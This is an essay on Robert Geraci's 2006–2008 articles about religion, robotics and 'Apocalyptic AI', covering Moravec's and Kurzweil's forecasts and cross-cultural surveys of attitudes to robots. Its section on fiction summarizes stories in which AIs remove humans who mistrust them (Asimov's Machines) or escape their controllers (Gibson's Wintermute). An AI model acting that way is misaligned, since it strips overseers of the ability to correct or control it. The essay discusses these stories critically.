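# Robert Geraci's early articles on robots, religion and Apocalyptic AI (2006–2008)

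## The robotics books and religious debates that Geraci started from

Robert Geraci is a scholar of religion who studies how people attach religious hopes to technology. He taught for years at Manhattan College in New York and now, according to AI and Faith's *Dr. Robert M Geraci*, holds a chair in religion and culture at Knox College. Between 2006 and 2008 he published three articles on robots and artificial intelligence (AI). He mainly argued that several well-known popular robotics books repeat the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian hopes for the end of the age, when God would replace a corrupt world with a perfect one and give the faithful new bodies to live in it. In the robotics books, intelligent machines bring the new world, and people enter it by copying their minds into computers. Geraci named this kind of writing Apocalyptic AI.

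Geraci came to the subject partly by luck. In a 2010 interview, TheoFantastique's *Robert Geraci*, he recalled wanting to write a doctoral dissertation on religion, science and art. The religion was Christianity, which he already knew reasonably well. The art was the work of Survival Research Labs, a group that stages performances with machines, and of the sculptor Wolfgang Laib. He chose robotics as the science because he thought it would be fun to learn about, and a cursory look at the popular books turned up "clear religious systems". A student of religion who looks for religion in a science may find it too easily, so the strength of his reading depends largely on what the books contain.

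Four of the robotics books matter most. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose products include a reading machine for the blind, wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

The forecasts begin with the falling price of computation. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) estimated the brain's computing power by starting from the retina, the best understood major part of the nervous system. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain and refreshes each one ten times a second. A computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one comparable result, which works out to a billion instructions per second for the whole retina, about the speed of the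 fastest commercial supercomputer of the day. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second. That was a million times the power of a typical desk computer. The cost of computation had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century, so he expected a personal computer to match the brain after two more such drops, in about forty years.

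If Moravec's compromise figure was wrong by a factor of ten, his predicted date would still move by less than seven years. But his calculation does not show how the software would be developed. For that, he relied on an analogy with evolution, in which engineers would give robots the abilities of simple animals and then of more complex ones, while conventional AI research supplied the reasoning.

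In his Scientific American article *Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil calculated that computer speed per unit of cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He attributed this to the Law of Accelerating Returns, under which every evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because each stage supplies the means for the next. By 2005 he was predicting that computers would pass the Turing test, showing intelligence indistinguishable from a human's, by the end of the 2020s. Soon afterwards, he expected the Singularity, a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life.

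Moravec and Kurzweil both expected machines to surpass the human level. Moravec thought they would reach it by 2040 and pass it by 2050. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he conceded that robots could displace people from existence rather quickly. This did not greatly alarm him, since he regarded the machines as humanity's children. He thought people could arrange a comfortable retirement under the care of "tame" superintelligences, though the future would belong to the wild ones. Kurzweil instead expected people to merge with machines by taking machine intelligence into their own brains, producing a civilization that would be mostly nonbiological but still human.

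But Moravec did not want to spend a long retirement watching. In *After Life*, he argued that genetic engineering would not help much, because an improved human would still consist of protein and slow neurons. Moving the brain into a robot body would not increase its limited intelligence. He concluded that the mind had to leave the brain, a hypothetical procedure now usually called mind uploading.

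In the operation Moravec described, the patient lies awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that imitates that layer. The patient can press a button to switch between the living tissue and the simulation, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then makes the switch permanent, removes the layer and goes down to the next. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the program runs in a new one. Because the patient never loses consciousness, it is hard to identify a moment of death. Afterwards the mind can run a thousand times faster, travel between planets as a laser signal, and keep backup copies in case of accidents.

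In the last stage of this future, as Moravec imagined it, a civilization spreads outward from the sun and converts lifeless matter into mind, until perhaps the entire universe thinks. He called this the "Mind Fire" in *Robot*. Kurzweil divided all of history into six epochs, beginning with physics and chemistry and ending when "the universe wakes up". Geraci (2010) recounts in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that both men thought sufficiently powerful minds could simulate dead people closely enough to bring them back. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who also wrote about robotics for a popular audience, didn't go so far. He expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

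### Why a copy would be the same person

This offers immortality only if the program running in the new body is still the patient. Otherwise, the surgeon has killed the patient and created another person with the same memories.

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, responded to the objection by distinguishing two views. Under body identity, a person is the particular stuff of a human body and survives only if that stuff continues. Under pattern identity, a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, whatever machinery supports it. Moravec defended pattern identity, writing that if the process continues, he continues, and "the rest is mere jelly".

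Moravec's main thought experiment is a matter transmitter, a kind of fax machine for solid objects. It takes a traveller apart atom by atom and sends a description to a receiver, which assembles a duplicate from local atoms. A believer in body identity must conclude that the machine kills the traveller. Moravec holds that the traveller's pattern passes from the old body through the beam into the new one and is never destroyed.

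Moravec argued that if a transmitter sent a person to two receivers, both travellers who stepped out could be the original, though this seems impossible. He compared a person to a message. A sentence printed in thousands of books is still one sentence, and it survives until the last copy and the last memory of it are gone. But a person is also a process, so two copies begin to diverge as soon as they have different experiences. On this view, nobody would die if one copy were killed at the instant of arrival, but killing one after a year of separate life would be the murder of a unique human being. A recent backup would therefore save most of a person, but not all.

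Kurzweil held a similar view and called himself a "patternist". He pointed out that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks, while the pattern they form continues. In his contribution to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he compared himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. He also acknowledged the problem that a sufficiently good copy of him would share his pattern.

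The problem is serious. The gradual replacement of a body's particles is good evidence that a person can survive a complete change of matter, but it leaves only one body at any time, so it does not establish that one person can be in two places. Moravec's comparison with a message covers that case only if a person, like a message, can have many copies, which his opponent denies. Moravec attributed the remaining fear of death to an evolutionary hangover from our "one-copy past". That may well explain why people feel the fear, but it does not show that they are mistaken.

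Moravec assumed that mind is entirely a product of interacting matter, yet he admitted that his conclusion had "clear dualistic implications", because a mind that can move between machines has an identity apart from any of them. Geraci uses "dualism" more broadly, to mean a division of reality into a good side and a bad side, such as mind and body. Moravec also expected uploaded minds to trade memories so freely that each would in the long run remember mostly other people's experiences. A person who escaped death by uploading might therefore cease to be a distinct individual and become part of something larger.

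### Apocalypse and apocalypticism

An apocalypse is properly a text that recounts a divine revelation, as Geraci and Robinson (2019) explain in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, though in everyday speech the word means a catastrophe that ends the world, such as a nuclear war. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) uses "apocalypticism" to mean the belief that a divided and alienating world will give way to a transcendent one, where people live in glorified bodies. Alienation here means feeling trapped in a world, or a body, that frustrates what one values most.

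A hopeful book can therefore be apocalyptic, and Moravec's and Kurzweil's books are mostly hopeful. A forecast that robots will kill everyone would not count as apocalyptic unless it also included a better world afterward.

### Earlier religious readings

Other scholars had already noticed religion in these hopes. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology had, since the Middle Ages, been part of a Christian project to recover through the useful arts the perfection that humanity lost with Adam's fall. He counted artificial intelligence among the project's modern forms.

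Theologians were more concerned with whether the new promises were compatible with those of traditional religions. Anne Foerst, who had worked with roboticists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw religious value in relationships with intelligent machines. Noreen Herzfeld, who wrote the 2002 essay *Cybernetic Immortality versus Christian Resurrection*, was warier. According to Geraci and Robinson, she thought digital technologies might bring benefits that correspond to what traditional religions promise, but that advocates of a posthuman future were at odds with most of what Christianity promises.

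The fullest theological critique appeared in June 2006. Michael DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, examined Moravec and Kurzweil together with Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University. Tipler had gone further than the other two in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), where he declared theology a branch of physics and defined a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test. He predicted that intelligent life would spread through the cosmos and survive even its final collapse, which he called the Omega Point. The collapse would take a finite time, but minds running as programs on the collapsing universe could still have an endless series of experiences.

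DeLashmutt called such systems "techno-theology", meaning that they rest religious hopes on technology. He criticized them for overconfidence about what information technology would be able to do, for uncritical acceptance of the idea of technological progress, and for treating technology as a fit object of "ultimate concern", the theologian Paul Tillich's phrase for what a person takes with final seriousness. As an example of overconfidence, he criticized Kurzweil for basing forecasts on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. Most experts, including Gordon Moore, did not expect this to hold forever.

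His deeper objection was that uploading at best postpones death, whereas in Christian teaching Christ has defeated death by passing through it, and believers follow him. Kurzweil came close to conceding that uploading only postpones death when he wrote that people would live as long as they wanted, which he called subtly different from living forever. The objection fits Tipler less well, since he did try to secure an unending life. In a companion paper, *Immanence for Transcendence*, DeLashmutt replied that even Tipler's immortality remains a continuation of finite existence and offers no union with an infinite God. That reply will persuade readers who already share the Christian hope, but it gives others little reason to think less of the immortality Tipler proposed.

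Geraci's approach does not depend on that hope. He compares the robotics books with ancient apocalyptic writings as a historian might compare two religious movements, without asking which offers the better salvation. Replying to a reader of the 2010 interview, he described himself as "agnostic on gods". In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, he argued that the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil deserve study "whether or not they are plausible", because they shape how the public discusses robotics. Kurzweil had called his own work a "spiritual quest", which gave Geraci some reason to treat these promises as religious.

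Moravec could be right about computers and still be writing in an apocalyptic pattern, so finding that pattern in his work is not evidence for or against his forecasts. Geraci was not wholly detached, however, since he wanted the religious claims in popular science to be open to public debate, partly because they give people reasons to fund robotics.

He developed the approach in three articles:

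- **2006:** *Spiritual Robots*, in the journal *Theology and Science*, on how religion shapes robotics in the United States and Japan.
- **December 2007:** *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, on the fear and attraction that intelligent machines inspire.
- **2008:** *Apocalyptic AI*, in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion*, the full statement of the thesis.

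## 2006: how religion shapes robotics in the United States and Japan

In *Spiritual Robots*, which compares the United States and Japan, Geraci argued that a culture's religious surroundings influence which robots its engineers build and how its people respond to them. In his account, American researchers hoped for a kind of salvation from the human body, while the Japanese found it natural for a machine to share in the sacredness of the world.

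Religion can have this influence even where few people are devout. When Geraci restated the comparison in 2010, he noted that the Western authors almost uniformly rejected the existence of God. He also cited Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religions, whose Japanese acquaintances regularly assured him that Japanese religion no longer existed. Reader thought people absorb religious ideas from their society without recognizing them as religious. That is plausible, but it makes Geraci's thesis hard to test, since someone who denies having religious beliefs may still count as influenced by religion.

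### The American side: a mind that needs no human body

Moravec and Kurzweil held that a person is a pattern of information, which would make the human body only one of the places where that pattern can be kept. In 2006 Geraci called this attitude "misembodiment". Ali (2019) quotes the main passages in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk", or The Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*. Information always needs something physical to hold it, so the self always needs some kind of body, but that body can be a computer. Geraci wrote that a virtual body then "becomes more significant than a human body", and he described this as a move toward a body purified of its humanness.

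"Misembodiment" describes Moravec's scenario more exactly than "disembodiment", since his robot surgeon moves the patient's mind into a new body. The word also better captures the similarity between this new body and the glorified bodies of ancient apocalyptic writings.

In 2006 Geraci was already using the name Apocalyptic AI for a community in which "only the mind counts". He took care not to attribute this outlook to Euro-American culture as a whole, but he insisted that apocalyptic trends were common among researchers in both the United States and Europe. A handful of popular books is weak evidence for that, because most researchers don't write them. Geraci also acknowledged that military goals influenced American robotics. A laboratory with defense funding has a reason to build certain machines regardless of what its staff believe about salvation.

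### The Japanese side: robots among sacred things

Shinto, Japan's indigenous religious tradition, recognizes a sacred power called *kami* in trees, rocks and rivers, in people and gods, and in things that people make. Geraci's central claim in 2006, which the anthropologist Gygi quotes in *Robot Companions*, was that the Japanese enjoy having robots around partly because of this belief. Geraci thought robots had a sanctity of their own, which made them "natural partners to human beings".

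One of the most striking examples, from his 2010 restatement, is a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura built in 1928 for the public celebration of Emperor Hirohito's accession. It looked much like a Buddhist sculpture, and some people offered prayers to it. Nishimura reasoned that if humans are the children of nature, the artificial humans they make are nature's grandchildren. His comparison keeps robots within nature, whereas Moravec, who also thought of them as offspring, expected them to leave biology behind.

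Geraci (2010) also discussed the roboticist Masahiro Mori, who wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, meaning the potential to become a buddha. The press liked to repeat this claim, but Geraci pointed out that it is weaker than it seems. Mori denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious, and he probably did not expect robots to meditate or become monks. In his Buddhism the Buddha-nature encompasses everything, including robots. They therefore have a place in the Buddhist story of salvation, but not a special one. This might explain why a Buddhist would not object to robots, but it hardly explains why Japan would want so many of them.

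When companies first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests performed rites for them and workers brought flowers. These ceremonies seem to be better evidence, because people were acting on the belief, but factories dropped them as the number of robots grew. Geraci himself wrote in 2006 that once the novelty wore off, "'animism' disappeared from the workplace". Animism is the belief that things such as trees, stones or tools have life or a soul. Gygi thinks this contradicts Geraci's general claim about the Japanese. It is at least a serious difficulty, since a robot that is sacred because everything is sacred should not stop being sacred when robots become common. Geraci could reply that people may still respect a thing after they stop holding ceremonies for it, but then the ceremonies are weaker evidence than they first appeared.

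The 2006 article also used the example of a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery, which Geraci took from a 1993 magazine report. The robot's designer and the curator of its chapel gave a journalist more practical reasons for it that year, saying that it never forgot an anniversary or made a mistake and that the service was free. Gygi does not think economic motives exclude religious ones, but the example does not show that anyone regarded the machine as sacred.

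His own explanation is that objects seem alive because of particular rituals and encounters, which does not require a general Japanese belief that everything has a soul. Priests consecrate a Buddhist statue in an "eye-opening" ceremony, after which worshippers treat it as the real presence of the Buddha, though nobody expects it to move. When Sony's robot dog AIBO pushed its head through a paper screen at an owners' meeting, its owner saw a mischievous personality where its developers would have blamed a sensor.

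### Do people in Japan feel differently about robots?

The largest recent comparison gives Geraci some support. In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023), Ikari, Sato and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how acceptable they found 13 incidents of someone mistreating a robot, such as repeatedly firing a pellet gun at one in the woods. Japanese participants objected more strongly, by about half a standard deviation.

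Religious belief had opposite associations in the two countries. Americans with stronger supernatural beliefs showed slightly less concern for robots, while Japanese participants with stronger beliefs showed slightly more. That is the pattern Geraci's argument would lead one to expect, but the regression coefficients were only -0.07 and 0.08. They also lost statistical significance once Ikari and colleagues included two more specific attitudes:

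| Attitude | United States | Japan | Association with concern for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism, the view that humans are the center and purpose of the world | Higher | Lower | Clearly negative in the United States (-0.22) |
| Animism, combined with a tendency to see human traits in objects | About the same | About the same | Positive in Japan (0.19), slightly negative in the United States (-0.06) |

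The Japanese participants were therefore no more animistic than the Americans, which counts against the idea that Japan accepts robots because its people see life in more things. But the researchers had left out a set of questions about divinity in nature as too specific to Shinto, so they may have missed the kind of animism Geraci had in mind. The results better fit a revised version of his thesis in which American anthropocentrism matters at least as much as Japanese animism, but they cannot show that religion produced either attitude.

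Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on East Asian and Western attitudes toward robots in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* and found mixed evidence that they differ. In a 2010 study, Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did. In a 2014 study, Japanese and European participants reported similar attitudes and levels of fear. Yam and colleagues favor a partly religious explanation for cultural differences and quote Geraci's 2006 article in support. But they acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they propose are untested, so their citation of Geraci is not independent evidence that he was right.

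MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, compared 479 faculty members at an American university with 237 at a Japanese one. They asked participants for their opinions and timed them sorting words and silhouettes into paired categories, assuming that people sort faster when they already associate the two things in a pair. The Japanese faculty reported feeling a little warmer toward robots than the Americans did, but both groups preferred people. In the sorting test, both groups associated pleasant words more strongly with humans than with robots, by similar margins. Both also associated weapons more strongly with robots, the Americans more so than the Japanese. MacDorman and colleagues found the similarities more striking than the differences, though university faculty may not represent their countries and 95% of the Japanese group were men.

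The roboticist Christoph Bartneck, with Suzuki, Kanda and Nomura, had earlier surveyed 467 people in seven countries about negative attitudes toward robots. The Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots, while the Japanese worried about the effect of robots on society and about the emotional side of dealing with them. Bartneck's team suggested that the Japanese had seen more of robots and so knew more about their shortcomings. Some participants came from groups with a special interest in robots, such as online forums, so this ranking of countries may not hold for the general public. The survey still counts against the simple view that the Japanese love robots and Americans fear them.

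These surveys all concern how people receive robots, so they provide little evidence about Geraci's other claim, that religion influences which robots engineers build. A comparison of the United States and Japan also covers only two countries, however many people are surveyed, and those countries differ in much besides religion.

### Labor, government policy and popular culture

Some of these other differences could explain a good deal. By 2000, Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. MacDorman and colleagues point out that Japanese companies usually retrained workers whose jobs they automated, while American companies more often dismissed them, so Japanese workers had less reason to fear robots. In Japan, 64% of bachelor's degrees were in science and engineering, compared with about a third in the United States. American funders put more money into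 defense robots, while Japanese funders put more into social robots, which directly affects what engineers build.

Japan also has an aging population and a low birth rate, and is reluctant to admit foreign workers. The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010), which draws on several years of fieldwork in Japan, describes persistent opposition to the 2002–2006 trade agreements that would have brought in foreign labor. Robots offered the government another way to care for the elderly. Gygi reports that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe pledged about $21 million for nursing-care robots, and argues that talk of a naturally robot-friendly Japan helps to market the country abroad. He also doubts that the animism behind this image is ancient. Little is known about early Shinto, and a group of Japanese intellectuals did much to popularize the idea of an original nature religion from the 1970s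 onward. If he is right, the religious explanation may be partly a product of the national image it is supposed to explain.

Popular culture is harder to separate from religion. Many Japanese people grew up with Astro Boy, a heroic robot, while Hollywood gave Americans the Terminator. Yam and colleagues suspect that animistic beliefs encouraged the friendlier Japanese stories. If they are right, religion has some of its effect through popular culture.

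The testimony of roboticists is also inconclusive. Geraci (2010) quoted Minoru Asada, an engineer at Osaka University, who attributed Japanese attitudes to a belief that everything has a soul. MacDorman and colleagues noted that many Japanese researchers had given the same explanation in past interviews, but none admitted to believing in animism personally. MacDorman and colleagues still thought religion mattered, mainly because Shinto, Buddhism and neo-Confucianism had never hindered Japanese science and technology. This is a weaker claim than Geraci's, and the evidence supports it better. Japanese robotics may have met less resistance because of religion, but the demand for robots came largely from industry and the state.

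### Ali's objection about race

Ali, who works at the Open University in Britain, objects to the American half of the comparison. He argues that Geraci treats the "purified" body, which has lost its humanness, as if it had no race. People read race largely from the skin, so anyone who hopes to discard the human body also hopes to discard one of the main marks of race. Ali adds that Western thought has long associated nonwhite people with the body and white people with reason. He considers the promoters of Apocalyptic AI predominantly white, male and Western, and he faults Geraci for noticing that American and European researchers shared an apocalyptic outlook but not that most of them were white. Ali found only two references to race in the works he consulted, one in the 2006 article.

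Ali's second complaint is that Geraci's "we" presents the concerns of a particular Western group as universal, as in the phrase "our traditionally religious concerns" from his 2010 book. Ali's larger thesis is that Apocalyptic AI serves, perhaps only as rhetoric, to preserve white dominance at a time when nonwhite people increasingly contest it.

Geraci did not contest the criticism when it appeared in *Zygon* in March 2019. In their introduction to the same issue, Geraci and Robinson called it a "powerful remonstrance" and agreed that it showed the importance to their field of critical race theory, the study of how race works through law, institutions and ideas. They did not say whether they accepted Ali's larger thesis. In a later article, *Religion among Robots*, Geraci wrote that the study of religion itself "arose as a tool of empire", which is at least close to Ali's concerns.

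The complaint about "we" weakens the 2006 article only slightly, since a comparison with Japan is one way of showing that Western hopes are not universal. The point about the body is stronger. Geraci was describing other people's ideal, not recommending it, but he could have asked who finds it easy to regard the body as irrelevant. People who have never been disadvantaged because of their bodies may find it easier than others. Still, neither this omission nor the fact that most of these writers are white establishes Ali's larger thesis that their forecasts serve to defend white power, and their fear of death is a simpler motive.

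The same question applies to Japan, though Ali does not pursue it there. Gygi notes that Japanese engineers design robots for Japanese settings and that people regard them as culturally Japanese. Nursing robots could replace care workers who are mostly Filipino. Some of the welcome for robots that Geraci credited to *kami* may therefore reflect a preference for machines seen as Japanese over foreign workers.

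## 2007: fear and attraction in robot fiction

In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, Geraci (2007) joined a dispute about a real robot, arguing that Western novels and films portray intelligent machines as both frightening and attractive, and that this mixture resembles what believers feel toward God. Surveys that ask whether people like or fear robots can miss the possibility that they do both.

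### The dispute over Cog

In the 1990s Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was building Cog, a robot with a head, torso and arms slightly larger than a person's. They thought humanlike intelligence needed a humanlike body and wanted Cog to learn a newborn's skills, such as making eye contact and grasping objects. Foerst (1998), in *Cog, a Humanoid Robot, and the Question of the Image of God*, wrote that the project aroused both fascination and fear. Even visitors who thought well of it felt uncomfortable when Cog behaved like a person. She suggested they felt this way because people expect machines to be obedient and inflexible, and because a machine that resembles them makes them wonder whether they are machines too.

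Foerst, a theologian, wanted to reconcile this worry with the Bible's statement that God made humans in his image. She understood the image of God as God's promise to start and maintain a relationship with people. On this view, human dignity does not depend on any special ability, so a person can believe in it while accepting a mechanical account of the body. She added that God's creative powers "are mirrored in Cog", since Cog is a creature of people, who are creatures of God.

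Gerhart and Russell (1998), in *Cog Is to Us as We Are to God*, noticed that Foerst's pairing of fear and fascination matched the theologian Rudolf Otto's description of how people experience God, though she had not mentioned Otto. They complained that she had given people's meeting with a robot the intensity of religious experience while reducing their relationship with God to a placid promise. They called the result "a bleached theology and a romanticized robotology". They also doubted that people really feared such robots, since *Star Wars* viewers did not seem afraid of the cheerful robot R2-D2. They wondered whether Foerst had collected any data.

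In her reply, *Embodied AI, Creation, and Cog*, Foerst (1998) cited Sherry Turkle's research on people's reactions to computer systems, as well as reactions she had seen among visitors and at her talks. This is some evidence of unease, but her own observations were informal, and she did not show that the same people felt both uneasy and attracted.

Geraci agreed that Foerst had offered little evidence, and he proposed drawing some from science fiction. He was a little unfair to her critics, since he treated R2-D2 as their whole case against the comparison with Otto. Gerhart and Russell had used R2-D2 mainly to question Foerst's observations. They had also cited HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a reminder that an intelligent machine could become a threat.

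### Otto's account of the Holy

Otto was a German Lutheran who published *The Idea of the Holy* in 1917. He thought descriptions of religion overemphasize its rational side because that side is easier to put into words. He saw the core of religion as a nonrational experience of the divine, which he called numinous.

The frightening side of this experience is the *mysterium tremendum*. *Mysterium* refers to the otherness of the Holy, which is so unlike anything human that no concept fits it. *Tremendum* covers awe, majesty and energy. The awe is a shudder that Geraci distinguishes from simple fear, such as the fear of a snarling dog. The majesty is so overpowering that people feel like nothing by comparison. They also sense an energy, because the Holy acts in their lives and directs history.

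Otto calls the attractive side of the Holy the *fascinans*. People want to possess the Holy and be possessed by it because it is the source of salvation. The believer feels terror and attraction toward the same being at the same time.

### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with a story about the Machines, advanced robots that run the world's economy for the greatest benefit of humanity. Asimov's robots must obey three laws, and the first forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Some people in positions of responsibility mistrust the Machines, which treat this as a threat to human well-being and systematically remove those people from their posts. When the robot psychologist Susan Calvin and the World Co-ordinator Stephen Byerley realize that the Machines now have the largest say in humanity's future, Byerley calls this "horrible"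 and Calvin calls it "wonderful".

Geraci thinks both are right, since the Machines reduce people to instruments but may also make them happy. The story fits Otto's scheme. The Machines have a power that no person can match, which corresponds to majesty, and they direct history, which corresponds to energy. They punish people who doubt them, though only mildly. They also offer a kind of salvation, a harmonious world that Geraci compares to Eden.

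Other parts of Otto's scheme fit less well. The characters can work out what the Machines are doing and why, so the Machines are hardly "wholly other". One character feels the horror and another feels the delight, whereas Otto describes one person who feels both. A worried politician and an enthusiastic scientist might disagree in the same way about a powerful central bank.

Geraci also discusses an earlier story in the book, about a robot called QT-1 that runs a space station and refuses to believe that humans built it. QT-1 worships the station as "the Master" and converts the other robots, who adopt a creed modelled on the Muslim profession of faith. Asimov mixes religion with technology here, but the believers are robots, so the story is weak evidence of how people respond to machines.

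### *Metropolis*, *Neuromancer* and *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*

In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), workers tend underground machines that keep the upper class in luxury. When a machine fails and kills many workers, the ruler's son sees it in a vision as Moloch, a god who receives sacrificed children. Later an inventor builds a robot double of Maria, the workers' peaceful leader. Both classes desire the robot without realizing that it threatens their lives.

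In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the economy depends on artificial intelligences, but an agency called the Turing Registry destroys any that seek freedom. One of them, Wintermute, escapes by uniting with its other half and merging with cyberspace, where it knows nearly everything. In the sequels, it has split into several beings that take the names of Vodun gods and reward their worshippers. These novels are Geraci's best example because the human characters treat the machines as gods.

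Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) takes place after a war has poisoned the Earth. Androids, which are artificial people, serve the emigrants on Mars and make life there bearable. Some kill their owners and flee to Earth, where Rick Deckard hunts them for a living. Deckard desires an android named Rachel while he hunts another of the same type. Geraci finds Otto's pattern here too, because the androids offer comfort, sex and the survival of the species, but lack compassion and may kill.

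The novel also contains a religion, Mercerism, which Geraci does not discuss. Its followers use a device to share the suffering of an old man named Mercer, and the androids cannot take part. Dick's characters therefore already direct their religious feeling toward Mercer rather than the androids.

### How much the stories prove

Geraci did not claim that all science fiction treats technology as holy, and he called his survey "very far from comprehensive". He also described these responses as peculiarly Western, which fits his earlier comparison with Japan. Within those limits, he shows that R2-D2 does not represent robots in fiction generally.

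Geraci's choice of examples still weakens any larger conclusion. He picked famous works that suited the comparison and was flexible about what counted as a fit. He accepted R2-D2 as an exception, but counted Robby, the equally friendly robot in *Forbidden Planet* (1956), as support because Robby stands for an alien technology that had wiped out its makers. He even found the pattern in *Star Wars* by turning from R2-D2 to Darth Vader's half-mechanical body. If a harmless robot can represent a dangerous technology, it is hard to think of a story that would contradict the pattern.

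It is also uncertain how much fiction can reveal about real attitudes. In his interview with TheoFantastique, Geraci said that nobody questions the value of Victorian literature for understanding what the English thought at the time. That is a fair defense of using science fiction as a source, but historians can check Victorian novels against letters and diaries. Novelists also have their own reasons for making machines both useful and dangerous, since they need robots that cause enough trouble to write about but are appealing enough for the characters to keep.

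Geraci himself made a similar point in 2010, observing that ideas such as mind uploading generally drive the plot in science fiction and are therefore more ambiguous there than in Moravec's or Kurzweil's books. Novelists such as Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow look for ways these technologies could cause problems. The mixture of fear and attraction may therefore come partly from the demands of storytelling.

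Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, argues that public engagement with a subject as technical as AI depends on "evocative stories" that help people join the debate. This supports the view that people draw on ideas from novels and films when they think about robots, but it doesn't show that visitors to Cog felt what Deckard felt. A direct test of Foerst's claim would measure fear and fascination in the same visitors.

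In 2007 Geraci wrote that science fiction offered "empirical support" for Foerst's claim and that people had in many respects raised intelligent machines to divine status. He later described the article more modestly, telling a reader of the interview who asked about it that the treatment of machines in science fiction "says more about our speculative lives" than about our practical ones.

Even if audiences feel both fear and attraction, they may not be experiencing anything holy. Geraci saw part of this difficulty when he responded to Victoria Nelson, who had argued in *The Secret Life of Puppets* (2001) that Americans unconsciously believe in the divinity of machines, partly because fiction gives machines nearly unlimited power. He replied that power alone does not make something divine, and he added the other features of Otto's Holy, including the promise of salvation. But people also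 fear surgery and hope it will save their lives, usually without treating it as divine. The interviewer at TheoFantastique mentioned that scholars have found similarities between Otto's account and people's responses to horror, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to religion or to robots.

Most of the fears in Geraci's examples are also closer to ordinary fear of harm than to awe. Asimov's characters worry about losing their jobs or their influence, and Deckard worries that an android will kill him. Lang's vision of Moloch and Gibson's Vodun gods are more persuasive examples because they involve sacrifice or worship. Geraci acknowledged another difference, which is that the salvation machines offer in science fiction never outweighs their threatening otherness, whereas for Otto's believer it can. This difference is large, since the believer trusts God despite being afraid, while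 someone who uses a machine but keeps a killswitch ready does not fully trust it.

### Who takes God's place?

Gerhart and Russell proposed in their title that a robot stands to people, its creators, as people stand to God, their creator. Geraci, who attributed the idea to Foerst, asked whether this analogy could explain why people respond to robots as they respond to the Holy. He answered that this response does not logically follow from the analogy. If people feel toward intelligent machines what they feel toward God, the machines occupy God's position in the comparison. He concluded that "we are to God as we are to artificial intelligence".

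Geraci is right that making something does not explain why its maker would be in awe of it. But both analogies can be true, because Gerhart and Russell's concerns who made whom and his concerns what people feel. People who carve an idol and then pray to it, for example, revere something they made. Foerst had not drawn Gerhart and Russell's analogy herself. In her reply she credited them with pointing it out and called it fruitful, but said she had left it out because it was useless in a dialogue with Cog's builders, who did not share the assumption that God exists.

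The reversal creates a difficulty for Foerst if the emotions are real. She wanted Cog to be a fellow creature that helps people understand themselves, but people do not normally regard a fellow creature with religious terror and longing. Gerhart and Russell had made much the same complaint, saying she had moved religious experience from God to the robot. Geraci set out to defend Foerst's observation against them but ended up sharing one of their main worries about her theology. He left the debate about the image of God to theologians.

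### Why popular robotics books borrow from religion

In science fiction the danger always remains, but in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books the promise of salvation mostly outweighs it. Geraci was already preparing his account of these books, and a footnote to the *Zygon* article defines apocalypticism as he would in 2008. He also considered the source of their authority in his chapter *Cultural prestige* (2007), whose subtitle calls popular robotics a "religion-science hybrid".

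Geraci restated the central idea in 2010, arguing that the authors, though not believers, use Jewish and Christian themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority. On this account, the books benefit from the prestige of both science, which makes the promise of immortality seem credible, and religion, which has already taught readers to regard immortality as the greatest thing anyone could offer.

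Geraci's 2010 book extends the argument to research funding. According to *Geraci Introduction and Ch. 1*, a set of questions for a course at Augsburg University, he contrasted Apocalyptic AI's funding requests with those of the physicist Steven Weinberg, an atheist who failed to win money for a giant particle collider. The contrast is suggestive, but the collider was also extremely expensive, so the example does not isolate the effect of religion.

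There is better evidence that the books reached people who work with robots. In a survey that Geraci promoted through robots.net and elsewhere, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. The survey doesn't show whether or why they trusted the authors. Moravec was a professional roboticist and Kurzweil a successful inventor, and readers might have listened to them for those reasons alone. An experiment could give readers the same technical forecast with and without the promise of eternal life and ask which version they found more convincing.

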